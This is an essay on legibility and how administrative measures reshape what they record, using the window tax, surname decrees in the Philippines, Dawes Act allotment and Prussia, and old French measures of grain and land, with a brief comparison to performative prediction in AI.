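# Legibility: how administrative measures reshape what they measure, and whether AI would do the same

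## What legibility means, and how a tax on windows changed houses

Legibility, in the study of government, is the degree to which an outsider, such as a tax official, can identify, count and compare people, land or goods from records alone. The American political scientist James C. Scott gave the word this sense in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), which asks how European states that once knew little about their subjects came to know so much. Much of his answer is that officials changed the things they were recording. They gave people permanent surnames, replaced local measures with standard ones, drew cadastral maps (which link each land parcel to an owner or taxpayer) and wrote uniform rules of land tenure, which settle who may use, inherit, rent out or sell land, and on what terms. These reforms made society easier for officials to understand from records, and they also changed society itself.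 AI systems may likewise change what they measure when their predictions or scores reach the people they concern. Computer scientists call it performative prediction when using a model changes the outcomes it predicts.

Scott compares official records to abridged maps, which cover only the slice of life that interests the official, usually the part he can tax or conscript. All maps are selective, but Scott also claims that a record backed by state power can remake what it depicts. Officials draw a cadastral map to find out whom to tax, the law then adopts the map's categories, and the result is a system of ownership that did not exist in that form before. He offers beekeeping as a parallel. Harvesting honey from a straw hive, where the comb followed no regular pattern, usually meant driving off the bees and often destroying the colony. The modern hive has removable frames and a barrier that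 keeps the queen out of the upper boxes, so the keeper can see how much honey there is and take only the surplus. Beekeepers replaced the old hive with one they could read, much as German foresters planted Norway spruce to make forests they could read.

Scott calls the effect a "fiscal Heisenberg principle", after the physicist whose uncertainty principle people often take to mean that measuring a thing disturbs it. The comparison is loose, because counting windows does not itself change them. In the case Scott uses to introduce the phrase, people were responding to the tax bill that followed the count.

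Such records make public health measures and poor relief possible as well as conscription, and he does not consider them bad in themselves. In his account, disaster requires four things together: simplified records, a "high-modernist" confidence that experts can redesign society rationally, an authoritarian state willing to impose the design, and a population too weak to resist it. The window tax in parliamentary Britain involved simplified records but little of the other three, which makes it a mild case and a convenient one to study.

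Windows were a proxy for wealth. A proxy is a quantity that someone measures or optimizes in place of the thing they care about. Proxy divergence is the gap that opens when the proxy improves or holds steady while the thing it stands for does not. Goodhart's law is that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people or systems act to raise it (or, where the measure sets a tax bill, to lower it). It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in the 1970s. Scott's principle overlaps with this law, but it concerns how the world changes, and that change can make the measure better. For example, once everybody has a fixed surname, a list of surnames does help to pick people out.

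### Three ways for a record and the world to agree

When a record and the world disagree, people can respond in three ways. They can correct the record, as a Frenchman named Lalouette, whom Scott calls hapless, tried to do by making the land map match the way villagers actually held their land. They can change the world to fit the measure. Scott thinks states have generally done this with common land, imposing individual ownership because their tax registers had room only for individual owners. Or they can falsify the record and carry on as before, which is best called conformity on paper. Under Russia's land reforms before the First World War, for example, some peasants registered consolidated farms but kept cultivating their scattered strips.

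A clerk in the capital who has only the register learns something true when it is corrected. In the other two cases, he sees agreement and learns nothing. He cannot tell those two cases apart, or distinguish either from a register that was right all along.

An inspection can expose a false entry, because the clerk can send someone to the village, who will find the strips still there. If the world has been refitted to match the register, the inspector will find the entry correct, and recounting will never reveal whether it still stands for what the clerk cares about. To find that out, the clerk needs an independent record, meaning evidence about the outcome that the measure under test neither produced nor shaped. For a tax on windows, that might be a list of rents or a doctor's notes.

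### The British window tax

William III introduced the window tax in England in 1696 to help pay for war and for replacing the clipped silver coinage. Its predecessor, the hearth tax of 1662, charged 2 shillings on every hearth and stove. People resented the hearth tax partly because collectors had to come indoors to count, whereas an assessor could count windows from the street. In *The Window Tax*, the economists Oates and Schwab (2015) used local tax records to measure how the window tax changed houses.

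The window tax began as a property tax, a speaker in the House of Commons explained in 1850. He said the house served as a guide to a man's wealth, and its windows as a guide to the value of the house. Either guide could be wrong. Adam Smith complained in 1776 that a country house renting for £10 might have more windows than a London house renting for £500, so that the poorer man paid more. Alfred Marshall, writing in 1890, thought windows a reasonable index of a household's general spending. Oates and Schwab point out that neither man discussed what people would do to their windows to escape the tax.

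The tax rate depended on the number of windows in a house. From 1747, a house with nine windows or fewer paid nothing for them, one with 10 to 14 paid 6 pence per window, one with 15 to 19 paid 9 pence, and one with 20 or more paid a shilling (12 pence). Every house also paid a fixed 2 shillings. The average income was a little under £20 a year, with 20 shillings to the pound. Because the higher rate applied to every window in the house, the yearly bill jumped at each threshold, which economists call a notch. The tenth window added 5 shillings, the fifteenth 4 shillings and 3 pence, and the twentieth 5 shillings and 9 pence.

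If households were trimming their windows to suit the bands, too many houses should stand exactly one window short of a notch. Oates and Schwab gathered records of 496 houses for the years 1747 to 1757, most of them in Ludlow, a market town in Shropshire, and found this pattern:

| Higher rate begins at | Two windows short | One window short | At the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 windows | 4.2% of houses | 18.8% | 4.2% |
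| 15 windows | 6.0% | 17.7% | 1.6% |
| 20 windows | 3.4% | 6.5% | 1.0% |

Altogether 43 per cent of the houses had exactly 9, 14 or 19 windows.

In 1761 Parliament lowered the tax's lowest threshold to eight windows. Houses with eight or nine windows paid a shilling for each, so an eighth window now brought a bill of 8 shillings. In a sample of 170 houses in Wiltshire and Hampshire from 1761 to 1765, 27.4 per cent had exactly seven windows, 5.1 per cent had six and 2.9 per cent had eight. Only 3.0 per cent of the earlier sample had seven. The two samples come from different parts of England, so local building habits could account for some of the difference. But it is hard to think of a habit that would produce such a sharp drop between seven and eight windows. Oates and Schwab quote the historian M. Dorothy George, who reported that when the tax reached houses with seven windows in 1766,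 the number of houses in England and Wales with exactly seven fell by nearly two-thirds.

A spike just below a threshold does not prove that anyone bricked up windows, because somebody may have lied about how many there were. The same article cites the recorded heights of French conscripts. Too few were recorded as just above 1.57 metres, the minimum for the imperial army, and too many as just below. The men could not have made themselves shorter, so the records were wrong, perhaps because men stooped or officials took bribes.

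The early window tax worked in much the same way. Householders boarded up windows until the collector had gone, or left a few sacks of grain in a living room to pass it off as a store, and many assessors took bribes. An act of 1747 set a fine of 20 shillings for every blocked window that a householder reopened without notice, at least twenty times the yearly tax on it, and evasion seems to have dropped a good deal. Oates and Schwab chose their sample years for this reason. Stricter enforcement pushed households from faking a lower count towards actually having fewer windows, which was now the safest way to reduce the tax. A Mr Byers, president of the Carpenters' Society in London, told Parliament in 1848 that nearly every house in Compton Street, Soho, had employed him to reduce its number of windows. In Edinburgh the builders of at least one apartment block left an entire floor of bedrooms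 without a window.

So the count became more accurate, and after 1747 the number of windows assessors recorded for an ordinary house was probably close to the actual number. They still had trouble with odd cases because the law never settled what counted as a window. A Cambridge professor paid tax on a hole in the wall of his coal cellar, and a man in Westminster paid it on a trapdoor.

What the number implied about the household had changed, and a simulation by Oates and Schwab gives some idea of how far. It rests on a simple choice. Suppose a household pays no tax on z₀ windows or fewer, and t pence on every window if it has more. Let v(z) be the most it would pay for its z-th window, p the price of a window, and z₁ the number it would choose if it accepted the tax. It stops at z₀ when

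∫ (v(z) − p − t) dz, taken from z₀ to z₁, is less than t × z₀.

The left side is what the extra windows are worth to the household after their price and their own tax. The right side is the tax the household would start to owe on its existing windows if it crossed the line. At the nine-window line of 1747, this was 9 × 6, or 54 pence a year. A household that stops at the line pays no window tax, but it goes without windows that it wanted and would have paid for. Economists call this loss, beyond any tax paid, the excess burden or deadweight loss.

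Oates and Schwab simulated 1,000 households with differing demand for windows and tuned the simulation to resemble their 1747–1757 sample. In the simulation, the tax lowers the average number of windows per house from 16.2 to 14.1 and leads 29.7 per cent of households to choose 9 or 14. For the households at those two counts, the excess burden equals 62 per cent of the tax they pay. Over the whole population it is 13.4 per cent of revenue, and raising one more pound through higher rates would cost households £0.23 on top of that pound.

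Oates and Schwab offer these figures only as orders of magnitude. Their model leaves out the 20-window threshold, and they had no outside evidence to check their estimate that a 10 per cent rise in the price of windows cuts demand by about 1.5 per cent. The burden also covers only what households would have paid for their own windows, so it excludes any illness that spread to the neighbours.

The most telling result for legibility is how many households stopped at nine windows. In the simulation 21.9 per cent of households end up with nine, but only 5.5 per cent would have had nine without the tax. The other 16.4 per cent would have had more. About three in four households recorded with nine windows therefore wanted more, and an assessor in the street could not tell which. Oates and Schwab had no data on what these households owned, and some people may simply have liked windows more, so it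 is an inference that the tax weakened the link between windows and wealth. The inference seems safe, because the assessor now wrote down nine for many households that would otherwise have had eleven, and so lost any difference in wealth between them and households that would have had nine anyway. The tax book also recorded no window tax for the households that had cut back to nine, so people whose entire loss was excess burden looked the same in the accounts as people the tax had not affected.

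The tax books contain evidence of the distortion only because the tax had bands, which produced spikes in the records. If every window had been taxed at a single rate, starting with the first, households would still have cut back, but the books would have shown no spikes. Oates and Schwab note that spikes are enough to show that a tax distorted decisions, but that a lack of spikes does not show that it didn't.

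Doctors provided independent evidence of the tax's effects. During a typhus epidemic in Carlisle in 1781, the physician John Heysham traced the outbreak to a house where six poor families lived with every spare window walled up. He counted 52 deaths. A reviewer advised Oates and Schwab to treat his opinion with caution, and that advice was reasonable because lice carry typhus, so six crowded families could have started an epidemic even with the windows open. The broader medical testimony is harder to dismiss. Medical officers petitioned Parliament in 1846 to abolish the tax as injurious to health, and Parliament did so in 1851, 155 years after introducing it.

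Tenements fared worst because assessors treated a whole building as one house. In *The Window Tax*, the working paper that preceded the article, Schwab and Oates (2014) give the example of two flats with six windows each, which counted as a single dwelling with twelve. According to the working paper, the residents paid the tax jointly, but the 2015 article has the landlord paying it. That would help explain why tenements fared so badly, since a landlord could save money by blocking windows in flats he did not live in.

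People knew about the harm during the century and a half that the tax lasted. A character in Henry Fielding's *Tom Jones*, published in 1749, grumbles that "we have almost blinded the house". When the prime minister, William Pitt, tripled the rates in 1797, people blocked thousands of windows the next day and chalked on them "Lighten our darkness we beseech thee, O Pitt!" Oates and Schwab think the tax lasted so long at least partly because governments were short of money, often due to war, and saw little room to lower any tax.

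### The French tax on doors and windows

France adopted its own version in 1798, under the government known as the Directory. Scott supposes that its inventor assumed the number of openings was proportional to the size of a dwelling. Peasants then built or altered their houses to have as few openings as possible. If the treasury made up the lost revenue by charging more for each opening, its accounts would look healthy while the houses got darker.

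The charge did go up early, when the *Loi qui ordonne la perception, pour l'an VII, d'un supplément* (*Bulletin des Lois*, 1799) added a supplement to the tax in March 1799. The law cites the urgent need to bring receipts up to the level of spending, so the increase reflects the treasury's needs and is not evidence that openings had already begun to disappear.

Scott dates the abolition of the tax to 1917, while other accounts give 1926. Both dates may be right. A French senator, Mignot (1973), described in *Modernisation des bases de la fiscalité directe locale* how new income taxes replaced the state's old direct taxes in 1917. Local councils relied on surcharges to the old taxes, and most people in small communes would escape the new ones, so tax officials kept calculating some of the old taxes purely as a base for the surcharges. If they treated the tax on doors and windows the same way,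 it could have ended for the state in 1917 and for the communes in 1926. Mignot names the levies on dwellings and businesses among those that survived in this form but does not mention doors and windows, so this remains a guess.

Scott's claim about health is best read as a conjecture. He writes that the effects on the rural population lasted for more than a century, but the passage gives no figures for illness or death and no comparison with places that had no such tax. "More than a century" is also how long the tax itself lasted, 119 years by his dates. Peasant houses may have had few openings before 1798 anyway, since glass cost money and openings let out heat. The British testimony makes some harm plausible, but it cannot replace evidence from France.

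Anyone walking down Compton Street could have noticed the bricked-up windows, and the people inside knew what they had given up. Other measures made deeper changes to names, fields and rights to land, and after a generation or two few people could remember the arrangements those measures had replaced. In those cases it is much less obvious whether changing the world to fit a measure hides the measure's errors, and from whom.

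## Permanent surnames

A permanent surname is one that a person takes from a parent, keeps for life and passes on to their children. Until at least the fourteenth century, most Europeans did not have one. A man had a given name, and when that didn't identify him, his neighbours added a detail such as his trade, his father's name, the hill he lived on or his limp. The addition might change when he moved house, and the miller and the priest might use different ones. This caused no trouble in the village, where people already knew the man and only had to work out which acquaintance someone meant.

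A tax collector from the capital had to find each man by his name. *The Production of Legal Identities Proper to States* (Scott, John Tehranian and Jeremy Mathias, 2002) illustrates the difficulty with a village of 1,000 men who share eight given names. If all eight are equally common, each name belongs to 125 men. Adding the father's name gives 8 × 8 = 64 possible pairs, each fitting about 16 men, and adding the grandfather's name reduces that to about two. Real villages were harder because some names were far more popular than others. If one man in four was called John, there would be 250 Johns, and about 62 of them would be John, son of John, even if men named John were no more likely than other fathers to give a son that name.

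The Welsh dealt with this by adding their ancestors' names. Scott repeats the story of a sixteenth-century Welshman who gave an English court his name as Thomas, son of William, son of Thomas, son of Richard, son of Hoel, son of Evan Vaughan. By the arithmetic above, that name would distinguish him in a place much larger than a village. The judge told him to give up the old style, and he took the name of his house, Mostyn. The long name identified Thomas better than the short one did. But his son's full name would have started with the son's own given name, so a clerk with an alphabetical list could not easily follow the family, or its land, from one generation to the next. An inherited surname makes that easy, which is a different function from distinguishing people who share a given name.

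In 1427 the government of Florence tried to list every household in its Tuscan territory, with its members and property, so it could tax them. According to the 2002 article, one household in three in the city declared a second name, compared with one in five in the secondary towns and one in ten in the countryside. Scott thinks such surveys created surnames as well as recording them. He warns that we often cannot tell whether a surname in a tax book was used outside it, so some of these second names may have existed only in the tax records.

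The drop from city to countryside fits his account, because the state's reach was weakest in the hills. Wealth could explain it equally well, since rich families lived mostly in the city, and a family with property to pass on had its own reasons to want a fixed name. The historian J. C. Holt argued in *What's in a Name?* (1982) that Norman landowners in England took the names of their estates as those estates became heritable, so that an heir who used the name also asserted his right to the land. No tax collector pressed them to do so. The Florentine percentages cannot separate the two causes, and both were probably at work.

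### The Philippine catalogue

The state's part is much easier to see in the Philippines. In November 1849 the Spanish governor general, Narciso Clavería, ordered everyone in the colony who lacked an inherited surname to take one from a printed list. *Franciscan Responses to Claveria's Decree on Apellidos* (Cruikshank 2021) quotes his reasons. On a tour of the provinces, he had found thousands of people using the same saints' names. Parents did not pass their names to their children, so priests sometimes could not establish whether a couple was too closely related to marry. Clavería also wanted a civil register to secure tax collection and labour service, and to expose people who had moved without permission or were hiding from the tax rolls. Scott comments that the names confused mostly administrators and tax collectors.

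People in the islands had their own naming habits. Lucero (2024) explains in *Pre-Claveria surname usage in Cebu* that people in Argao, a town on the island of Cebu, usually carried two Christian names, and a man called Jose Alverto might call his children Agustin Alverto and Maria Alverta. Only some families passed a second name down in this way. In Lipa, a town south of Manila, brothers and sisters often had different surnames, according to Batangas History's *Narciso Claveria's 1849 Decree and the Surnames of the People of Lipa*.

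The catalogue contained 141 pages of names. The heads of the religious orders had collected indigenous names for it, and the compilers added Spanish surnames and then words for plants, minerals, places and the arts. The official total was 60,662, but the newspaper column *Ten things to know about the Catalogo* gives 53,517 as the number of surnames that can be read with certainty, excluding blanks and duplicates. The first is Aacain and the last is Zurrar. Families in Lipa received names such as Perejil (parsley), Mosca (fly) and Morcilla (blood sausage).

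Each provincial governor sent all or part of the catalogue to the parish priest of every town. The priest and the town's officials were to approach each family, which chose a name or received one. The priest then listed the old and new names and signed three clean copies. In Albay province, governors seem to have shared out the catalogue in alphabetical order, so nearly everyone in Tabaco District got a name beginning with B or C. Domingo Abella, a former director of the Philippine national archives, described the alphabet as laid out "like a garland" over Albay and its neighbours. In most of the Philippines, however, the names came from all parts of the catalogue, according to the historian Norman Owen, whose work Cruikshank draws on, though people sometimes tell the Albay story of the whole country.

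A family could keep its old surname if it could show four generations of use. Batangas History describes a looser rule, under which only families with names on a prohibited list, mostly very common ones, needed that proof. In Lipa the Catigbacs, Dimayugas and Macasaets kept theirs. In Cebu City, Chinese mestizo families such as the Climacos and some Spanish mestizo families, such as the Dutertes, kept surnames they had taken in the 1700s. Prosperous English families also fixed their names early, but wealth evidently did not always create a demand for surnames. Many of Cebu City's elite families took them only after 1849, as Lucero reports from the work of the historian Michael Cullinane.

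### Whether the new names took hold

In August 1850 Victorino del Moral, the Franciscan priest of Majayjay in Laguna, told the government that the job was close to impossible. He had about 14,000 parishioners spread over the town and 61 outlying settlements. Residents might leave for Manila from one day to the next, and the headmen meant to help him often wrote poorly or not at all. Even the existing list for church and tribute was incomplete. He agreed that courts mistook people for one another, but in his experience this happened more because people didn't know, forgot or lied about the name in the baptismal register than because so many were named after saints.

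Cruikshank thinks this last point missed the decree's purpose. Shared names were a nuisance, but the state's real difficulty was that names did not pass down the generations, and any word would do for a surname as long as children inherited it. Clavería complained loudly that names failed to tell people apart, but he set out to secure the other service a name can perform, linking parent and child.

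Cruikshank found surprisingly little direct evidence that the priests carried out the order. The best of it comes from Tigaon, in the Bikol region, where the 1849 parish list has the old names and the 1851 list gives the new names beside them. Cullinane states that every parish in Cebu had complied by the end of 1850. According to initial findings that Lucero cites, nearly 90 per cent of surnames in present-day Cebu come from the decree. That strongly suggests the names took hold there, though it doesn't show how quickly people began using them. Scott infers that part of the population escaped the decree, because the catalogue lacks surnames such as Magsaysay and Macapagal, both of which later belonged to presidents.

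Enforcement helps explain how a word from a list became a family's actual name. According to Scott, officials were to refuse any petition, deed or other document that used an unregistered surname, and schoolteachers were to stop pupils from using any other name among themselves. A farmer could ignore his new name at home, but he needed it whenever he wanted something from the government, and his children grew up with it.

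One result was an unplanned record of migration. Owen noticed surnames beginning with B and C in Tigaon's registers in the 1850s, and took their bearers to be migrants from Tabaco District, 30 kilometres away across the mountains. The birth, marriage and burial registers also gave places of residence, which tended to support his guess. Before 1850, a common surname such as De la Cruz would not have shown that someone was a migrant.

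Scott reports that the decree also left officials with great trouble tracing property and tax payments from before the change, because many of the new lists left out people's previous names, though they were supposed to include them. People could still be traced where a priest had written down both names, as in Tigaon. They could also be traced in Lipa, where the local historian Renz Marion Katigbak compared old and new names in the parish registers of 1850 to 1855. In his sample, people called De la Cruz took more than seventy different surnames, and those called De los Santos took about fifty. This broke up fewer families than it might seem, because sharing the name De la Cruz had never meant that people were related.

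*Ten things to know about the Catalogo* rejects two beliefs that many Filipinos now hold: that people with the same surname must be related, and that a Spanish surname shows Spanish descent. It explains that the ancestors may simply have taken the same name from the same page of the catalogue. The first belief is more plausible within one town because, according to Batangas History, only one family in each municipality could claim a given surname. Yet in Katigbak's sample, the name Lucillo went both to people who had been De la Cruz and to people who had been De los Santos. The list of names alone does not show whether these people were close relatives, who often had different surnames before the catalogue, or whether the priest broke the rule.

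A century and a half later, economists used the surnames for roughly Clavería's purpose of tracing families through a list. *Politician Family Networks and Electoral Outcomes* (Cruz, Labonne and Querubin, 2015), a working paper published in revised form in the *American Economic Review* in 2017, uses the names of 20 million people in 709 municipalities. They came from a household survey the government carried out between 2008 and 2010 to decide who should receive help against poverty. Filipinos usually carry their mother's family name as a middle name and their father's as a last name, so one person's two names record a marriage between two families. The economists linked two families if they found at least one such marriage. They measured how central each family was, for instance by how often it lay on the shortest chain of marriages connecting two others.

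The average political family was more central than 90 per cent of the families in its municipality. The same mayoral candidate also won more votes in villages where their family was more central. In a separate survey covering two provinces, a one-standard-deviation increase in a challenger's centrality was associated with a 0.24-standard-deviation increase in vote buying, which suggests that relatives help to hand out the money and check that voters vote as agreed.

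The analysis depends on surnames identifying real families. If two unrelated families in a town share a name, the method merges them into one, which then appears to have married more widely than either did. The economists partly guard against this by comparing the same candidate across villages and by allowing for the number of people in each village with the candidate's family names. A merger could still distort the map within a village. But these errors would produce the main result only if they were correlated with the vote across villages, and there is no obvious reason they would be.

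### The Dawes Act: deeds, heirs and surnames

In the United States, officials changed names and landholding together, whereas Clavería's decree left people on their land. The General Allotment Act of 1887, usually called the Dawes Act, allowed the president to divide reservations, which tribes held in common, into private plots. The head of a family was to receive 160 acres, a single adult or an orphan 80, and any other child 40. The government could then buy the remaining land and open it to settlers.

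Officials needed surnames because of the wording about inheritance. The government was to hold each plot in trust for 25 years for the person who had received it, or for that person's heirs "according to the laws of the State or Territory". Many owners would die before the 25 years were up, so officials had to know who the heirs were. State law gave land to a lawful spouse and children. A clerk looking for them on an agency roll would expect a husband, wife and children to share a name, but mostly they did not. In many tribes each person had an individual name and might earn new ones, and relatives often called each other by a kinship term instead.

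In 1890 Thomas Jefferson Morgan, the commissioner of Indian affairs, instructed his agents to record the members of each Indian family under the same family name. He warned in a circular that inheritance would soon follow state law, and that the Indians would otherwise suffer confusion and loss. Agents usually made the father's name, or a translated or shortened version of it, the surname of his wife and children. From 1903 the government employed Charles Eastman, a Dakota physician, to revise the names of the Sioux for the same reason.

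Each step was reasonable given the one before it. A private plot needs a deed, the deed must pass to heirs, and heirs are easier to find if they share a surname. But a surname taken from the father assumes that he heads the family and that descent runs through him, whereas among the Crow of Montana, children belonged to their mother's clan. The Act made much the same assumption, since it gave 160 acres to the head of the family and no plot to a married woman in her own right. In 1891 Congress gave every individual an equal share, but officials kept giving out fathers' surnames, so the roll showed a Crow child's tie to the father and left out the clan. Anyone in the clan could have told a probate official which clan the child belonged to, but the roll had no place to record it.

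John Collier, a later commissioner of Indian affairs, reported to Congress in 1934 that Indian landholdings had shrunk from 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million. He blamed the government's sale of "surplus" land, sales by the people who had received plots, and the government's sale of plots whose owners had died. Much of the land was lost in ways that had nothing to do with surnames. Morgan wanted surnames partly to protect heirs, and some families probably did keep land because officials could trace them, but a traceable title also made a plot easier to sell.

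Accurate records of heirs also failed to keep the remaining land useful. When an owner died without a will, the heirs usually received shares in the whole plot, and their own heirs received shares of those shares. In *Hodel v. Irving* (1987), the United States Supreme Court described a 40-acre plot in the Dakotas that had 439 owners. None of them had a piece of it they could have farmed as their own. The plot earned $1,080 a year, and a third of the owners received less than five cents each. The government spent an estimated $17,560 a year administering it.

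Evidence about how people were living came from a separate survey, *The Problem of Indian Administration*, which a team under Lewis Meriam published in 1928. It covered health, income, schooling and land, found widespread poverty, and attributed much of it to the allotment policy. Congress ended allotment in 1934, 47 years after it began. Tribes and a minority in Congress had objected from the start, so the long delay was in getting the government to act on evidence it already had.

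### Prussia, where officials wanted the difference back

In March 1812 a Prussian edict declared that Jews who already had permission to live in the kingdom were natives and citizens, provided they took a fixed family name within six months. Many Jewish men there still used a given name followed by their father's, so surnames changed with each generation. The edict also required Jews to keep their business books in German or another living language. In return they could live where they liked, buy land and enter most trades, but the edict postponed a decision on government posts.

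The edict covered only the territory Prussia held at the time. The government did not extend it to the land Prussia gained or regained in 1815, including Posen, which had a large Jewish population. Many Jews in those provinces therefore had neither the surnames nor the rights. An order of 1845 required Jews in the parts of the kingdom not covered by the edict to take fixed, hereditary surnames, but it did not grant them equal citizenship.

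From 1822 nobody in Prussia, Jewish or Christian, could change a family name without the king's permission. In 1836 the government also forbade Jews to give their children "Christian" first names. Dietz Bering's *The Stigma of Names* (1992) traces these rules and shows how names became a means of setting Jews apart. The earlier reform had helped to create what officials now saw as a problem. A man with a German surname and a German first name was easy to find in a register, but his name no longer showed his religion, and the government wanted it to show that too.

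The ban was based on a mistaken idea of which names were historically Christian. Jewish leaders in Berlin asked the scholar Leopold Zunz to investigate, and his *Namen der Juden* (*Names of the Jews*, 1837) used centuries of documents to show that Jews had long used many of the names the ban would have taken from them. In this case, an independent record appeared within a year because the people affected had a scholar who could compile it and a capital city in which to publish it.

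In 1867 the king gave regional authorities the power to decide on changes of surname, but people still needed an official's consent. A Jewish family that had chosen a surname in 1812 to gain its freedom could therefore need permission to change it two generations later.

### What people gain from being on the register

In *Registration and Recognition* (2012), the historians Keith Breckenridge and Simon Szreter collected evidence that registration also helps the people being registered. They argue that it recognizes a person, and that someone who can prove a name, a birth or a marriage can claim things that others would deny them. Szreter's main example is England, where Thomas Cromwell ordered every parish in 1538 to record baptisms, marriages and burials. Families used the entries to prove inheritances. Under the Poor Law, the system of local relief funded by parish taxes, poor people had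 to show that they belonged to a parish, and a written record could help them prove it against ratepayers who didn't want to pay.

This is a serious objection to any account in which only officials benefit from legibility. It also applies to some of the cases above. The Jews of 1812 gained real rights along with their surnames, and the Philippine survey that exposed political families existed to find households in need. But being registered helps people only as much as the claims it lets them make. The English pauper could ask a magistrate to order relief. The owners of the 40 acres in the Dakotas had their names correctly recorded, but many of them could claim only a few cents a year.

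Melissa Lee and Nan Zhang looked for the benefit across many countries. In *Legibility and the Informational Foundations of State Capacity* (2017), the two political scientists argue that a state which knows its population can stop people from enjoying public services without contributing to them, and so can provide more of those services. They needed a measure of how much a state knows, and they found one in the ages that people report to a census. Where nobody has reliable records, too many people give an age that ends in 0 or 5. The measure, known as Myers' index, takes the percentage of people p whose age ends in each digit d, after an adjustment for the fact that there are fewer old people than young, and compares it with the 10 per cent one would expect:

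M = ½ × the sum of |p_d − 10| over the ten digits.

If everyone reports their age accurately, M is close to 0. If half the population reports ages ending in 0 and the other half reports ages ending in 5, M is 80. Lee and Zhang report that states with more accurate age data tend to be better at collecting taxes and supplying public goods.

This is an ingenious measure of legibility because a government gains little by faking the last digit of people's ages. But it may also measure numeracy, since economic historians use the same bunching of ages to estimate how many people could count. People who have been to school will know their ages whether or not the state has recorded them. Schools are a public good, so some of the link could run from services to accurate ages. Zhang and Lee (2020) later studied literacy itself in *Literacy and State-Society Interactions*. The 2017 results make it plausible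 that legible societies get better services, but they don't show how much of the difference comes from the state's records. They also concern legibility in general, and a country can have accurate ages without surnames.

Most Icelanders have no permanent surname. They still take a parent's given name with an ending that means son or daughter, so Jón's children Einar and Anna are Einar Jónsson and Anna Jónsdóttir, and Einar's children will be Einarsson or Einarsdóttir. Icelanders have argued for a century and a half about whether to change this, according to the title of Kendra Willson's article in Parkin's collection *Family Names*. Some families do have surnames, but since 1925 the law has barred people from creating new ones.

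Icelandic officials can identify people without relying on the permanent surnames that Clavería thought necessary in 1849. The national register gives every resident a ten-digit number that begins with their date of birth. Tax offices, banks and hospitals use it to tell one Einar Jónsson from another, without changing what people call each other. The number is still an administrative identity, and a more exact one than any surname, so Icelanders are no less visible to their government than Filipinos are to theirs.

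Iceland may have been lucky in its timing. It has fewer than half a million people, and it set up its national register in the 1950s, when nearly everyone could read and births were already recorded. Father Victorino had 61 settlements and headmen who could barely write, so he would have found numbers no easier to assign than surnames. The number also doesn't show who is related to whom. Icelanders keep that in a separate online genealogy called *Íslendingabók*, which covers most of the people who have ever lived in the country. A couple can use it to find out how closely they are related, which Clavería's priests often could not tell.

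## Standard weights and measures

Units of measure, like names, once worked best among people who already knew what they meant. Scott reports that in eighteenth-century France a *pinte* held 0.93 litres in Paris and 3.33 in Précy-sous-Thil. The *boisseau*, or bushel, held about 13 litres in Paris and nearly 79 in Bordeaux, according to the French glossary *metrologie ancien regime*. Next Big Idea Club's *Beyond Measure* repeats an estimate that the country had more than 1,000 units with over 250,000 local variants. A royal minister could not tell which of two provinces was short of food by comparing their prices for a bushel of wheat.

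The metric system replaced these units with a few that mean the same everywhere, which made France easier to govern from Paris. But many ordinary people had asked for uniform measures before officials imposed them, because lords could use local measures to cheat them.

### What local measures recorded

Scott takes much of his account of the old units from the Polish historian Witold Kula. Kula's *Measures and Men* (Kula 2014), first published in English in 1986, has separate chapters on land, grain and bread. Kula called traditional measures "expressive of man and his work" (quoted in *Plus or Minus One Ear*, London Review of Books).

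French peasants often counted land in *journaux*, or days of work. A steep, rocky field might take twice as long to plough as the same area of rich bottomland, so it counted for twice as much. The count also depended on equipment, since a better plough could turn a four-day field into a three-day one. Other units were based on seed. A *rasière* of land was as much as a farmer could sow with one rasière of grain, about 3,500 to 4,500 square metres. Farmers sowed good soil more thickly than poor soil, so the amount of seed a field took was a fair guide to its average harvest. In Ireland people spoke of a "farm of one cow" or a "farm of two cows", from which a family could judge roughly whether it could live there.

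A hectare records only area. Two fields of one hectare look identical in a register even if one takes three days to plough and the other six. Old units such as the journal, a day's ploughing, recorded the work but not the area. To anyone outside the village, "six journaux" could mean a small bad field or a large good one, and a clerk who added up the journaux of two villages got a total that meant very little.

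Some features of the old units can be explained without reference to work or power. *Toward an economic theory of customary measurement* argues that people chose units that were easy to use and agree on, which would explain why so many divided by two or twelve and so few by ten. A shopkeeper can halve a measure by eye. The theory is less helpful in explaining why people fought over the size of a bushel.

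### A rent of ten bushels

Lords and tenants fought over the size of the bushel because the number of bushels owed was hard to change. Tenants regarded the customary rent as settled, often after a long struggle, and resisted even a small increase. A lord who wanted more grain could instead change how much a bushel held. He might bring a larger basket, have the grain poured from shoulder height so that it packed down, or insist on a heaped bushel where custom had called for a level one.

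The French scholar Marin Mersenne worked out in the seventeenth century what a heap was worth. Scott repeats his figures from Kula: a level boisseau held 172,000 grains of wheat and a heaped one 220,160. The larger number is exactly 1.28 times the smaller, so Mersenne probably multiplied by a ratio and did not count the heap. For a tenant who owed ten bushels, the change from level to heaped works out as follows:

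- Level: 10 × 172,000 = 1,720,000 grains.
- Heaped: 10 × 220,160 = 2,201,600 grains.
- Hidden increase: 481,600 grains, which is 2.8 level bushels or 28 per cent.

The rent roll listed ten bushels in both years. But if the tenant harvested 40 level bushels each year, his rent rose from 25 to 32 per cent of the crop, and he kept 27.2 bushels instead of 30.

Heaps varied a good deal in size. *Grain packing in early standard capacity measures* (2006) cites a conventional heap of one-eighth of the measure's contents, which would make the ten bushels 11.25. It also cites a Scottish trial of 1618 in which a measure of the same proportions as the bushel supported a heap of nearly half its contents, which would make the ten bushels almost 15.

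The vessel could also grow. Kula estimates that the bushel used to collect the main feudal rent in France grew by a third between 1674 and 1716. A lord who both enlarged the bushel by a third and heaped it would have collected about 17 of the old level bushels for every 10 owed (10 × 4/3 × 1.28). But a lord who stopped heaping and made the bushel 28 per cent bigger received the same amount of grain as before. The historian Charbonnier dates Paris's change from the heaped to the level boisseau to 1669–1671. Scott presents the growth Kula found as a gain for the lords, and much of it probably was, but some may have made up for lost heaps.

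The number of bushels was a proxy for the amount of grain, but the amount changed while the number stayed the same. An auditor who checked the rent roll against deliveries would have counted ten bushels and found nothing wrong. In *Markets standards and transactions*, a study of measurement in British trade, Velkar makes the same point about heaped measures, where the quantity changes but is still nominally one bushel.

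A tenant could tell when the lord was taking more grain, because he had less to eat, but to prove it he needed a measure that the lord did not control. Some towns kept a standard bushel made of metal, or had one carved into the stone of the church or town hall. This could settle an argument about the size of the basket, but not about how high to pour the grain or whether to heap it. People also argued for generations about the strickle, the stick used to level the grain, because a round one pressed more grain into the bushel than a sharp-edged one.

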